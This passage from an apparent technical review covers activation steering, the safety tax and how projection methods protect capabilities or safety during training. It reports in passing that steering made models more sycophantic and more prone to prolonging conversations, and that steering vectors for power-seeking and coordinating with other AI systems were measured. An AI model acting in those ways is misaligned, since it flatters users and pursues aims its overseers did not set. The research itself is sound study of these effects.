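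Part of that difference reflects the size of the intended change. The best methods closed more than half of the possible gap on refusal in two of the three models, but less than a fifth on bias. Still, the behaviors that changed look related. Sycophancy and attempts to prolong conversations worsened most consistently. Refusing and disagreeing both withhold something the user wants, so removing one may well weaken the other.

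Other side effects fit accidental overlap better. Depending on the model, reducing hallucinations shifted political answers by up to 28 points to the left or 25 to the right. Removing refusals badly damaged moral judgment in Llama but hardly affected it in Qwen. In Llama, two methods that improved moral judgment also increased bias, though one would expect bias to fall if the two behaviors were related. Training arranges features differently in each model, so the side effects of accidental overlap should vary between models. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as an explanation but have not tested it.

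All else being equal, a wider model should have less accidental overlap. Siu and colleagues also tested Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, whose layers are narrower than those of the 7-billion model. For one form of ablation, the ratio of intended improvement to side effects rose with model size, from 4.0 to 8.5 to 9.7. For another, it rose from 4.7 to 7.6, then fell to 4.6. This is a weak test because larger models probably also store more features.

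The choice of method also changed which behaviors got worse. Two methods made Llama's answers to factual questions more accurate, but one reduced the number of answers that contradicted a supplied text, while the other increased it. The model and the goal were the same, so this side effect depended on the vector and how the researchers applied it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict which behaviors will change, and in which direction, from the model's weights and its unsteered outputs.

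### Why weak steering costs little

Weak steering can bring much of the benefit of strong steering with little of the harm to other behaviors. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives this from how a language model chooses its next token. The model scores each candidate token by taking the inner product of the final activation vector with a vector for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities. If steering with strength r moves the final activations in proportion to r, every score also changes in proportion to r.

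Take a model that can either give an acceptable answer or an unacceptable one. Let B be the probability of the acceptable answer minus the probability of the other, and let B₀ be its value before steering. A good steering vector raises the acceptable answer's score relative to the other by an amount proportional to r, which we can write as 2ar. Converting the scores into probabilities then gives

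B = tanh(ar + arctanh B₀).

For small r, B rises by about (1 − B₀²)ar, so the gain is linear in the strength.

On an unrelated question, the same vector should not systematically favor right or wrong answers. Suppose it changes the score of each wrong answer, relative to the right one, by r times a random number with mean 0 and variance s². The odds against the right answer are multiplied by the average of e raised to these changes. The linear terms average to zero, which leaves a factor of about 1 + r²s²/2. If the model originally gave the right answer with probability P₀, that probability falls by about P₀(1 − P₀)s²r²/2. On a single question the linear terms may not cancel, so some questions get easier and others harder, but these changes average out over many questions.

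The gain is therefore proportional to r and the loss to r². Halving the strength halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter. With a = 1 and s = 0.5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their measurements, the formulas give:

| Strength | B (−0.5 before steering) | Probability of a right answer (80% before steering) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 78% |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 69% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 49% |

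Most of the benefit comes at a steering strength of 1, with a loss of two percentage points. Raising the strength from 2.5 to 5 adds almost no benefit and loses another 20 points.

Wolf and colleagues tested the prediction on two versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, steering them toward or away from harmful and racist answers. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse each behavior, with a moderate loss of accuracy on knowledge questions. Accuracy on those questions and on programming tasks was highest near zero strength and fell along a curve of roughly the predicted shape as steering grew stronger. The size of the gain was harder to predict, because estimates of a from the activations were between 0.1 and 0.4, while estimates from the behavior itself were between 0.5 and 3.

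If a developer applies k perpendicular steering vectors of equal length at once, the squared length of their sum is k times that of one vector, so by the same argument the expected loss on unrelated questions grows in proportion to k. By halving every strength, the developer could make four times as many adjustments for the same total loss. This advantage disappears if the vectors all point the same way, because the loss then grows in proportion to k².

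Even weak steering can change related behaviors. If weakening refusals always makes a model more sycophantic, the linear terms don't cancel, so even a weak push increases sycophancy in proportion to how much it reduces refusals.

### Stronger pushes and better directions

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two Gemma models toward 500 concepts, testing 14 strengths for each. Another language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails on any one scores close to zero.

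Stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method. In later layers it kept strengthening the concept, but in earlier layers the concept grew stronger and then faded, so past a certain point more steering both weakened the concept and made the answer worse.

Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best for each concept on half of the instructions, then scored it on the other half. They also measured how well each method detects a concept, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

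| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained to produce the desired answers (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1 and the difference between averages both steer by adding one vector to the same layers of the same models, yet ReFT-r1 scores more than twice as high. Since the layers are equally wide, the gap in scores must come from the vector. The probe detects concepts as well as ReFT-r1 but steers far worse, as one would expect if the vector for writing a concept differs from the vector for reading it.

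Prompting does better still, so the network can evidently express a concept and follow an instruction at the same time, though adding a fixed vector usually fails to make it do both. A prompt changes the activations differently at every token and layer, so the limit on fixed vectors in one layer doesn't apply to it. The ranking of the other methods may change, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all.

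### Steering several traits at once

The simplest way to steer several traits is to add up their vectors. In the tests described earlier, which combined up to four vectors, both the traits and the coherence of the text deteriorated as the number grew. One cause is that the vectors differ in length. *ORBIT* reports that the longest trait vector in one layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate the sum. Its method instead rotates the part of the activation that lies in the space spanned by the trait directions, without changing its length, and acts only on tokens whose activations point away from a desired trait. In tests with up to three traits at a time, it produced stronger and more balanced changes, and more coherent text, than other methods that need no training.

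Another approach makes the vectors perpendicular. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) penalizes overlap between vectors during training and points out that 4,096 dimensions leave plenty of room for a handful of perpendicular ones. However, perpendicular write vectors alone don't guarantee independent control.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) measured the interference between pairs of traits in Llama 2, including seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. The vectors for power and coordination had a cosine similarity of 0.87. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so fitting many directions into a limited space is very unlikely to explain this overlap alone. The traits are related, or the examples used to compute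 the vectors mix them.

To fix this, they set each trait to a level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. They write the part of the activation in the plane of the two vectors as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ and choose z₁ and z₂ separately. Changing z₁ doesn't change z₂, so the two traits are independent by construction in these coordinates.

The method made the model's behaviors more independent, though not completely. Over ten combinations of strongly overlapping traits, it roughly doubled the range over which one trait could vary while the other was held at full strength in either direction. The average disturbance from varying the second trait fell from 1.51 to 0.83, measured as the score difference between the two possible answers. The remaining interference shows that the network doesn't respond along the coordinates the researchers chose. The method still pushes along u₁ and u₂, changing only the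 size of each push.

Warmth and sycophancy were harder to separate. The unsteered model preferred the warm answer on 61.5% of questions and the sycophantic one on 85%. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered these figures to 26.5% and 46%. Adding a warmth vector raised warmth only to 30%, while the new method raised it to 43%; sycophancy was 51.5% in both cases. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute part of the remaining loss to a real connection between the two traits. Their training data also contained almost no examples that were warm without being sycophantic, so there was little data on that combination for building the vectors.

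### Steering only when the input calls for it

In conditional steering, a program compares the activations for each prompt with a stored direction and applies the steering vector only if the similarity passes a threshold, so the vector can't affect answers to other prompts. Siu and colleagues compared this with two unconditional settings. The standard one rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. The other omitted this check, which made steering against refusals and hallucinations more effective but often more than doubled the side effects.

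For refusals, conditional steering was as effective as steering without the check, with side effects close to those of the standard setting. For hallucinations, it was usually the most effective of the three and added only minor side effects. It did worse on bias, because the bias prompts were so similar to ordinary instructions that the program often steered when it shouldn't have. It also failed in one case with Llama, where steering against answers that contradict a supplied text left the model more biased, worse at moral judgment and more willing to answer harmful requests.

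Conditional steering avoids conflicts between behaviors that arise on different inputs, but not between behaviors that matter on the same input. For example, if a user makes a harmful request and also wants praise for it, removing the refusal can still affect how much the model flatters them.

### Poor directions, abnormal activations or too little width

Strong steering may fail because it produces activations that the later layers did not receive in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of capability by assuming that normal activations lie near a curved surface, and that the later layers perform worse the further steering moves activations from it. Other experiments support this assumption.

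*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If a model arranges the days in a circle, a straight line between two of them passes through the inside, where no day lies. Steering along a straight line gave outputs far from any the model normally produces, while steering along a surface fitted to the activations kept outputs close to normal. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that ordinary steering vectors often have to be at least as long as the activation they are added to. It uses a second network to move the steered activations back toward normal ones, which made the text more fluent for a given strength of the concept.

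*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that uses the normal spread of the activations to find the least disruptive change, since disturbing some directions does more damage than disturbing others.

Ogasawara and colleagues' measurements allow a more direct comparison between the effects of overlap and of steering too strongly. The table shows how much their model's preference for wealth-seeking answers varied when they changed a second trait.

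| Second trait | Cosine with wealth-seeking | Adding vectors | Setting levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Myopia (preferring short-term rewards) | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Overlap between the vectors does not seem to be the main cause of the disturbance. The myopia vector was nearly perpendicular to the vector for the behavior it disturbed, but simple addition still caused almost three quarters as much disturbance as it did with the power vector. Setting levels reduced the disturbance from the myopia vector by more than half, despite the small overlap. Overlap mattered more for corrigibility, where the disturbance from addition fell from 2.2 to 1.3 as the cosine fell from 0.81 to 0.30.

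In another test, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 on truthfulness, toxicity and bias. The unsteered model scored 63% on truthfulness. Adding vectors at their original strength lowered the score to 43.5%, and restricting the strength to the range where the model responds steadily still left it at 54%. Setting the level instead of adding vectors raised it to 84%. Changing how the vectors were applied therefore turned a loss into a gain without changing the model's width.

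These results support the objection that many steering failures come from the method. They don't rule out packing as a cause, because a strong push also magnifies small accidental overlaps. Suppose 100 equally strong, nearly perpendicular features are active in a layer of width 4,096, so that each contributes about a tenth of the activation's length. A push as long as the whole activation typically has a component along an unrelated direction of 1/64 of that length, or about 16% of a normal feature's signal. A push a tenth as long would cause a disturbance of under 2%. To separate packing from the other causes, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models at several widths, steer them equally strongly and compare the side effects.

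## Improving safety while preserving capabilities

Developers usually make a model safer by training it further, which changes its weights permanently. This often makes the model worse at other things, such as mathematics or following instructions. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two safety datasets in which larger safety gains came with larger losses of general ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods with a low tax.

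### The tax rate

Young's theory of the tax deals with the activations in one layer. The safety direction v and the capability directions cᵢ are read vectors of length 1. If safety training moves the activations by a vector δ, safety rises by v · δ and capability i changes by cᵢ · δ.

The length of δ can't exceed a budget, B. Safety training often includes a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities too far from where they started, and the budget is a simplified version of that penalty.

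Take a single capability whose direction c is at an angle α to v, and suppose that training changes this capability by D. Then δ has a component of length D along c, which leaves at most √(B² − D²) for directions perpendicular to c. Each unit along c changes safety by cos α, and each unit along the best perpendicular direction raises it by sin α. The largest possible safety gain is therefore

S = D cos α + √(B² − D²) sin α.

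For example, an angle of 127 degrees has a cosine of −0.6 and a sine of 0.8, which gives:

| Change in capability | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| −0.6B | 1.00B |
| −0.3B | 0.94B |
| −0.1B | 0.86B |
| 0 | 0.80B |

A developer who pursues only safety loses 0.6B of capability. Giving up 6% of the safety gain halves that loss, and giving up 20% avoids it entirely.

For several capabilities, Young defines the tax rate τ, which ranges from 0 to 1, as the squared length of v's projection onto the span of the capabilities' directions. The part of v outside the span has length √(1 − τ), so the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). In the example, τ is 0.36, which gives 0.8B.

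The tax rate τ doesn't show whether safety training will reduce a capability, because squaring removes the sign. Angles of 53 and 127 degrees give the same τ, but at 53 degrees pursuing safety alone would raise the capability by 0.6B. In the formula, safety and capability rise together at angles near zero and conflict severely near 180 degrees, although Young describes angles near zero as the hardest case, where any safety gain reduces capability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the tax is sometimes negative in practice, meaning that safety training improves a capability.

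Young notes that the joint tax rate of several capabilities can be lower than the sum of their individual rates, because the capabilities may overlap. It can also be much higher. Suppose v is (1, 0) and two capabilities have the directions (0.1, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0.995). Each has a tax rate of only 0.01, but together they span the whole plane, so their joint rate is 1. Protecting both would therefore rule out any safety gain, even though protecting either one alone would barely reduce it.

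### Separating intrinsic overlap from packing

Young then splits the tax rate into an intrinsic part and a packing part. If the capability directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, and if the ones unrelated to safety point in random directions, then on average

τ ≈ Σγᵢ² + m/d.

Here γᵢ is the part of the cosine between safety and capability i that comes from intrinsic overlap, and m is the number of protected capabilities that are unrelated to safety. The term m/d comes from Pythagoras' theorem. The squares of v's components along d perpendicular axes add to 1, so m randomly oriented axes account for m/d of that total on average.

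For a layer of width 4,096 with no intrinsic overlap, the formula gives:

| Unrelated capabilities protected | Tax rate | Safety gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 87% |
| 2,000 | 0.49 | 72% |
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 15% |

Protecting capabilities exactly reduces the possible safety gain only slightly until the number of protected capabilities becomes a sizable fraction of the network's width. With 4,096 independent capabilities protected, no safety gain is possible, which agrees with the rank limit.

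Doubling the width to 8,192 while protecting 2,000 capabilities would raise the remaining gain from 72% to 87%. If the number of protected capabilities also doubled, the gain would stay at 72%. Young proves that the packing part disappears with scale if the protected set grows more slowly than the width, and persists if the two grow in proportion. It isn't clear which case describes real models. Larger models have more abilities for developers to protect, but many of those abilities may share a few directions.

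Young suggests that persuasive and manipulative writing may overlap intrinsically, since both require a writer to model the reader's beliefs and anticipate objections.

Young proposes telling the two parts apart by measuring the squared cosine between safety and each capability in models of increasing width. It should be about 0.00024 at width 4,096 and half that at 8,192 for an unrelated capability, but stay near 0.09 for a capability with an intrinsic cosine of 0.3. Young has not run this test, and results from existing model families would be hard to interpret. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* points out that the Qwen2.5 models differ in depth and pretraining settings as well as width.

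### When two safety goals conflict

Protecting a capability can create a conflict between two safety goals that would otherwise be independent. Suppose that refusing harmful requests and admitting uncertainty have perpendicular directions, but each has a cosine of −0.6 with directness, so both make the model less direct. If the developer allows directness to fall, a single change of size B can raise both goals by 0.71B. If the developer holds directness fixed, any loss of directness from refusing more harmful requests must be offset, and it could be offset by admitting less uncertainty.

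Young calculates the angle θ between the parts of the two safety directions that remain after removing the capability. If ρ is the cosine between the original safety directions, and a and b are their cosines with the capability, then

cos θ = (ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

In statistics, this formula is called the partial correlation, which measures how two quantities relate when a third is held constant. In the example, θ is 124 degrees instead of 90, and the largest gain both goals can make together falls from 0.71B to 0.37B.

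The angle shrinks if the two goals affect the capability in opposite ways. With cosines of 0.6 and −0.6, it is 56 degrees. Young concludes that preserving a capability can help resolve a conflict between safety goals. However, the angle only compares each goal's gain with the most that goal could gain alone under the same constraint. In this example, both goals can still gain 0.71B each, the same as without the constraint. A constraint only rules out options, so it can't raise the largest joint gain.

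### How far the theory applies

The theory assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to fixed directions in one layer and that the change is small. However, safety training moves the activations differently for every input, and Young replaces these movements with their average. The average may be adequate for predicting average benchmark scores, but much less adequate for predicting how a model responds to someone trying to get past its safeguards.

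Young also shows that the theory fits several earlier findings. For example, one type of safety training restricts its changes to a few dimensions. With eight of 4,096 dimensions, it should disturb an average capability by about 0.2%, and researchers had reported losses within 1%. Young doesn't count this as evidence, because any theory that allows a continuous range between full conflict and full independence would also fit. A tax rate also can't be read as a percentage loss in benchmark accuracy. A cosine of 0.1 gives a tax rate of 0.01, but pursuing safety alone would change the capability by 0.1B.

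### Protecting the inputs that general tasks use

Null-space constrained policy optimization, which Niu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is meant to improve safety without reducing capability. The researchers ran 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks through a model and recorded the vectors entering each weight matrix. Adding an update Δ to a matrix doesn't change its output for an input x if Δx = 0. The researchers therefore identified directions along which the recorded inputs have almost no component, and projected every safety update so that it affects only the part of an input along those directions.

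If Δx were zero for every recorded input in every layer, the model would process those samples exactly as before, however large the update. This would be stronger than a first-order guarantee. In practice, the inputs use almost every direction at least slightly, so the method treats directions as unused if their use falls below a threshold, and part of each update still affects the recorded inputs.

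Niu and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using reinforcement learning on 11,000 safety examples. They tested the models on seven safety and seven capability benchmarks. The table compares the Qwen results with those of W-DOOR, an earlier safety training method.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Before | W-DOOR | Null-space method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 13.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
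| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 41.9% | 15.0% | 19.5% |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 81.7% | 57.9% | 82.0% |
| Harder mathematics, MATH | 74.8% | 37.2% | 75.1% |
| Instruction following, AlpacaEval | 94.4% | 76.0% | 94.3% |

The two methods made Qwen about equally safe on HarmBench, but only W-DOOR made it worse at mathematics. The network could therefore become this much safer without that loss, which means that most of the capability W-DOOR removed on these tests was lost because of how it changed the weights.

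On Llama, the null-space method reduced harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%. The largest capability loss was 2.9 percentage points, on instruction following, while mathematics and programming scores all changed by less than one point. Young writes that the method's larger losses were in mathematics and programming, which doesn't match these results.

The same training without the projection also made the models safe, but it clearly reduced their capabilities. Adding the usual penalty on changes in output probabilities protected capabilities but reduced safety. Training with the projection moved the weights further than either alternative, so the size of a change alone doesn't determine its side effects.

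Protecting more inputs leaves fewer directions for improving safety. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general samples from 500 to 2,000, capabilities improved and safety tended to decline. Young's formula predicts this trade-off, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it is due to packing. None of the benchmarks specifically tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is the side effect where intrinsic overlap seems most likely.

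### Protecting the gradients of a few capabilities

The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* protects gradients instead of inputs, an idea borrowed from research on training models on one task after another. It computes one average gradient for helpfulness and another for truthfulness, each from about 200 examples. It then removes the part of each safety update that lies in the plane of these two gradients, and recomputes the plane every few steps.

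They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples, first on safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They used four safety and six capability benchmarks, including these (higher is better for all of them):

| Benchmark | Llama: before | Standard | Projected | Qwen: before | Standard | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
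| WildChat (safety) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| AdvGLUE (robustness) | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The projection avoided about 60% of Llama's loss in instruction following and almost all of Qwen's. However, Llama lost part of its safety gain, and Qwen's knowledge score fell further than with standard training. Protecting just two dimensions out of billions still prevented much of the capability loss, which suggests that a large part of it came from changes along a few shared directions.

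Protecting a gradient mostly helped only the behavior it represented. In a version of the experiment that used only the paired answers, standard training reduced Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. Protecting only the truthfulness gradient brought it back to 3.2%, but didn't change the score for helpful, honest and harmless answers, which stayed at 87.5. Protecting only the helpfulness gradient raised that score to 88.7 but left SimpleQA at 1.9%. A developer therefore can't count on protecting a capability without including examples of it.

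The researchers also trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, which allows a rough check of whether the loss in capability shrinks as models grow. With the paired answers, the unprotected loss in instruction following fell from 6.5 points in the model with 0.5 billion weights to 2.2 in the 3-billion model and 1.1 in the 7-billion model. With training on safe answers, the losses were 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points. Only the first pattern resembles a packing effect, and it could have other causes because the models differ in more than width.

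### Why protection can wear off during training

Both methods have to keep working over many training steps. Springer and colleagues argue that null-space projections protect against only the first step. They study the reverse problem, where later training on harmless tasks damages safety, but the geometry is the same.

The analysis uses the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to changes in its weights. If the model already performs a behavior as well as it can, a small weight change Δθ damages that behavior by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. Moving a small distance s along a direction with sensitivity λ therefore causes damage of about ½λs².

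This formula also gives a bound on safe updates. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) shows that the changes with damage below ε form an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere. It extends √(2ε/λ) along a direction with sensitivity λ, so a direction with one ten-thousandth of the sensitivity allows a change 100 times as large. In tests on Llama 3 8B with 30 tasks, the predicted damage accounted for 99% of the variation in the actual damage. The bound is less strict than null-space projection because it allows small changes in sensitive directions.

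A two-dimensional example shows how training can drift into a sensitive direction. Suppose movement along x improves a model's mathematics, and movement along y damages its refusals. At first, moving along y doesn't improve mathematics, so training moves only along x. But as x changes, moving along y starts to help with mathematics too, at a rate κx. Over a training time t, x grows roughly as t and y as κt²/2. If the damage is ½λy², it grows as λκ²t⁴/8, which matches the fourth-power growth that Springer and colleagues prove in general. If training had pushed along y from the start, the damage would have grown as t² and been larger early on, so starting perpendicular to y delays the harm.

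Projection would prevent the damage in this example by removing the y component from every update, so that y never changes. The fourth-power theorem describes training without projection, so it doesn't prove that projecting every update will fail. Projection can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, because a direction that was harmless at the start may become sensitive. Springer and colleagues expect this rotation and conclude that a projection has to follow the sensitive directions throughout training.

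There is some evidence that recomputing the protected plane during training helps. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Qwen scored 3.4% on SimpleQA when the plane was recomputed every five steps, 2.9% when it was recomputed every ten, and 1.5% when it was never recomputed, about the same as with no protection. Other scores were less clear, and the fixed plane gave the best knowledge score. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless training concentrates safety sensitivity in late parts of the network, so the geometry does change. It also finds that safety can fail even when no training examples have gradients that conflict with it.

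A first-order guarantee covers only one small step and only the directions as they are at that step. Even then, it may not protect a behavior that the model already performs as well as it can. The gradient of such a behavior is zero, so there is no gradient direction to remove from the update, and all the damage comes from the second-order term.

Springer and colleagues' experiments support only part of their explanation. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. Training all of Qwen's weights on 100 math problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42, while Llama's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. Llama's score was 1.10 when they limited training to low-rank updates, so training doesn't always make a model's answers more harmful.

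They also found that safety sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. When they trained all the weights, the more harmful datasets moved the weights further along those directions, with one exception. The pattern wasn't clear for low-rank updates. These results link damage to movement in sensitive directions, but they don't show that curvature caused the movement, because measuring the curvature term would have taken too much compute.

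### Whether safety has directions of its own

Developers can also use projection to protect safety during later training. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of null-space constraint as Niu and colleagues, but to the inputs that harmful prompts produce, so that the model keeps responding to those prompts as before. Other defenses try to find weight directions specific to safety and prevent later training from changing the weights along them.

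Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no set of directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most. They then trained the aligned models on either math problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update along those directions. Compared with keeping an equally large part along random directions, this preserved more of the improvement in math, but also more of the harmfulness. The directions therefore seem to strongly affect behavior in general.

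In another test, they trained the models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the same directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Compared with removing random directions, it reduced mathematical ability more and harmfulness no faster.

These findings are evidence against defenses that depend on a separate safety subspace. They are compatible with the success of Niu and colleagues' method, which needs only directions that general tasks hardly use. Ponkshe and colleagues studied ordinary alignment training, which was not constrained to avoid shared directions. Their results show that such training changes safety and general abilities through the same directions, but not that every way of improving safety must do so.

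## How many conditional behaviors a network can compute

Many behaviors that developers want are conditional. For example, a model might have to give dosage information if the user is a clinician. Representing a condition takes only a direction in activation space, but the network also has to compute whether the condition holds, so the number of weights is the limiting resource. The number of features a layer can represent may grow exponentially with its width, but the number of conditions it can compute grows at most roughly with the square of its width.

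### Why a condition costs more than a direction

Let x₁ be 1 if the user is a clinician and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the question is about dosage and 0 otherwise. The behavior should switch on only when both are 1, which is the logical AND of the two features. A linear readout can't compute AND, because if it gives 0 when neither feature is active and when either is active alone, it also gives 0 when both are active. A single ReLU neuron is enough, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise.

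Giving every AND its own neuron quickly becomes expensive. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and a million features form about 500 billion.

The width of the stored vector is a much smaller problem. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how wide a vector must be for threshold units to read the AND of every pair of features from it, assuming that the features have random directions and that a few, chosen at random, are active. For 10,000 features with ten active, their formulas give widths between about 1,150 and 1,840, depending on how the thresholds are set and how strictly errors are counted. The formulas are exact only in the limit of very many features. A layer of width 4,096 would be wide enough for all 50 million pairs, but each pair needs its own readout unit with its own weights, so the layer would have to feed 50 million units.

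Li and colleagues also find that errors cluster. If an inactive feature happens to give a strong reading, its ANDs with several active features can switch on together. Accidental side effects on conditional behaviors may therefore cluster around a shared condition.

### Counting the possible tasks

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) ask how large a network with a fixed architecture must be to compute any list of m ANDs when only its weights can change from list to list.

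Their lower bound comes from counting. If the weights take up B bits, they have at most 2^B possible settings, and each setting makes the network compute one list of ANDs. B must therefore be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible lists. With 1,000 features, choosing one of the 499,500 pairs takes about 19 bits, so the weights need at least about 189,000 bits for an ordered list of 10,000 ANDs, however the network shares its neurons.

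In general, the number of bits must grow at least as fast as m log m. A layer of width d whose input also has width d has d² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, the width must therefore be at least of order √(m log m). Merely representing m features takes a width of order log m.

Doubling the width raises the limit on ANDs much less than it raises the number of nearly perpendicular directions. If each weight stores one bit and specifying m ANDs takes m log₂ m bits, one matrix of width 4,096 could specify at most about 850,000 ANDs, and one of width 8,192 about 3.1 million. In the earlier example, the same doubling raised the number of directions from about 28,000 to 780 million.

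Many of the required bits specify the order of the list. If it didn't matter which output carried which AND, the example would need only about 71,000 bits. But the order usually matters to a developer, because recognizing a clinician's dosage question should release dosage information rather than unrelated content.

The proof assumes nothing about how the network calculates, so it holds for any activation function. It also covers networks that make mistakes, for example on up to 10% of the test inputs. For this case, Adler and Shavit consider a large set of lists whose correct answers differ from each other on more than 20% of the test inputs, so no single setting of the weights can stay within the 10% limit for two of them. As Shi and colleagues point out, the test inputs are only the pairs on the list. If every pair counted, a network that never switched anything on would be correct about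 98% of the time in the example, without any information about the list.

The bound applies to an architecture that has to handle every list. A list with a simple pattern, such as the list of all pairs, can require far fewer weights.

### Sharing neurons between conditions

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), shows how a layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtract 1 before the ReLU, so that the neuron fires when at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of two features, they average all the neurons connected to both.

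A small version has six features, A to F, which form 15 pairs. Ten neurons are enough if they connect to the triples ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE and CDF. Each neuron serves three ANDs, and each pair of features shares exactly two neurons. The readings for three of the ANDs are:

| AND | Neurons averaged | Only A and B active | A, B and E active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ABC, ABD | 1 | 1 |
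| A and C | ABC, ACE | 1/2 | 1 |
| C and D | CDE, CDF | 0 | 0 |

When only A and B are active, a threshold of 3/4 gives the right answer for all 15 ANDs. When E is active as well, the reading for "A and C" rises to 1 even though C is inactive. Suppose A means that the user is a clinician, B that the question is about dosage, C that the user writes in French and E that the patient is a child. A clinician who asks in English about a child's dose would then trigger the behavior meant for clinicians who write in French. This error comes entirely from having too few neurons, since 15 neurons, one for each pair, would avoid it.

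In the general construction, each pair shares more neurons, and the false signals shrink as the layer gets wider. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required width grows only as log⁸ n, where n is the number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, log⁸ n is about 25 billion. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs, but far more than the width of any real layer. If the input features are in superposition, the width has to grow roughly as √n.

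Adler and Shavit need a different arrangement because their network has to compute an arbitrary list of ANDs. They assign each AND a small random set of neurons, called a channel, and send both of its features to those neurons. Suppose the channel for "clinician and dosage" consists of neurons 3, 17 and 40. If both features are active, each of these neurons receives 2, subtracts 1 and outputs 1. Another channel may also use neuron 17, so one active feature from each channel can make that neuron fire even though neither AND is true. The average over the three neurons is then only 1/3, so a threshold at 1/2 removes the false signal.

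Channels work well for features that appear in few ANDs. A feature such as "the user is a clinician" might appear in hundreds, and its signal would spread over a large part of the layer. For features that appear in more than about m^(1/4) of the ANDs (10 out of 10,000), Adler and Shavit use other arrangements, including one closer to Hänni and colleagues' method.

The complete construction needs a width of order √m · log m, close to the lower bound, and about m log² m weights. It guarantees correct answers only if at most two features are active. Allowing v active features multiplies the width by a factor of order v · 2^v · log n, and for ten features v · 2^v alone is about 10,000. The lower bound already applies when two features are active, so the width needed for ten could be anywhere between that bound and the width of this construction.

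### How thresholds remove errors between layers

A network usually computes conditions in several steps. For example, it may first have to compute from the conversation whether the user is a clinician, and later combine that with the topic. Small errors in one layer carry into the next, and Hänni and colleagues note that they can grow exponentially. If an error of 0.01 doubles in every layer, it passes 0.5 after six layers, and a condition that is on (1) can no longer be distinguished from one that is off (0).

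A linear readout passes this interference on, but a threshold can remove it. For example, two ReLUs can round a reading x to a clean value:

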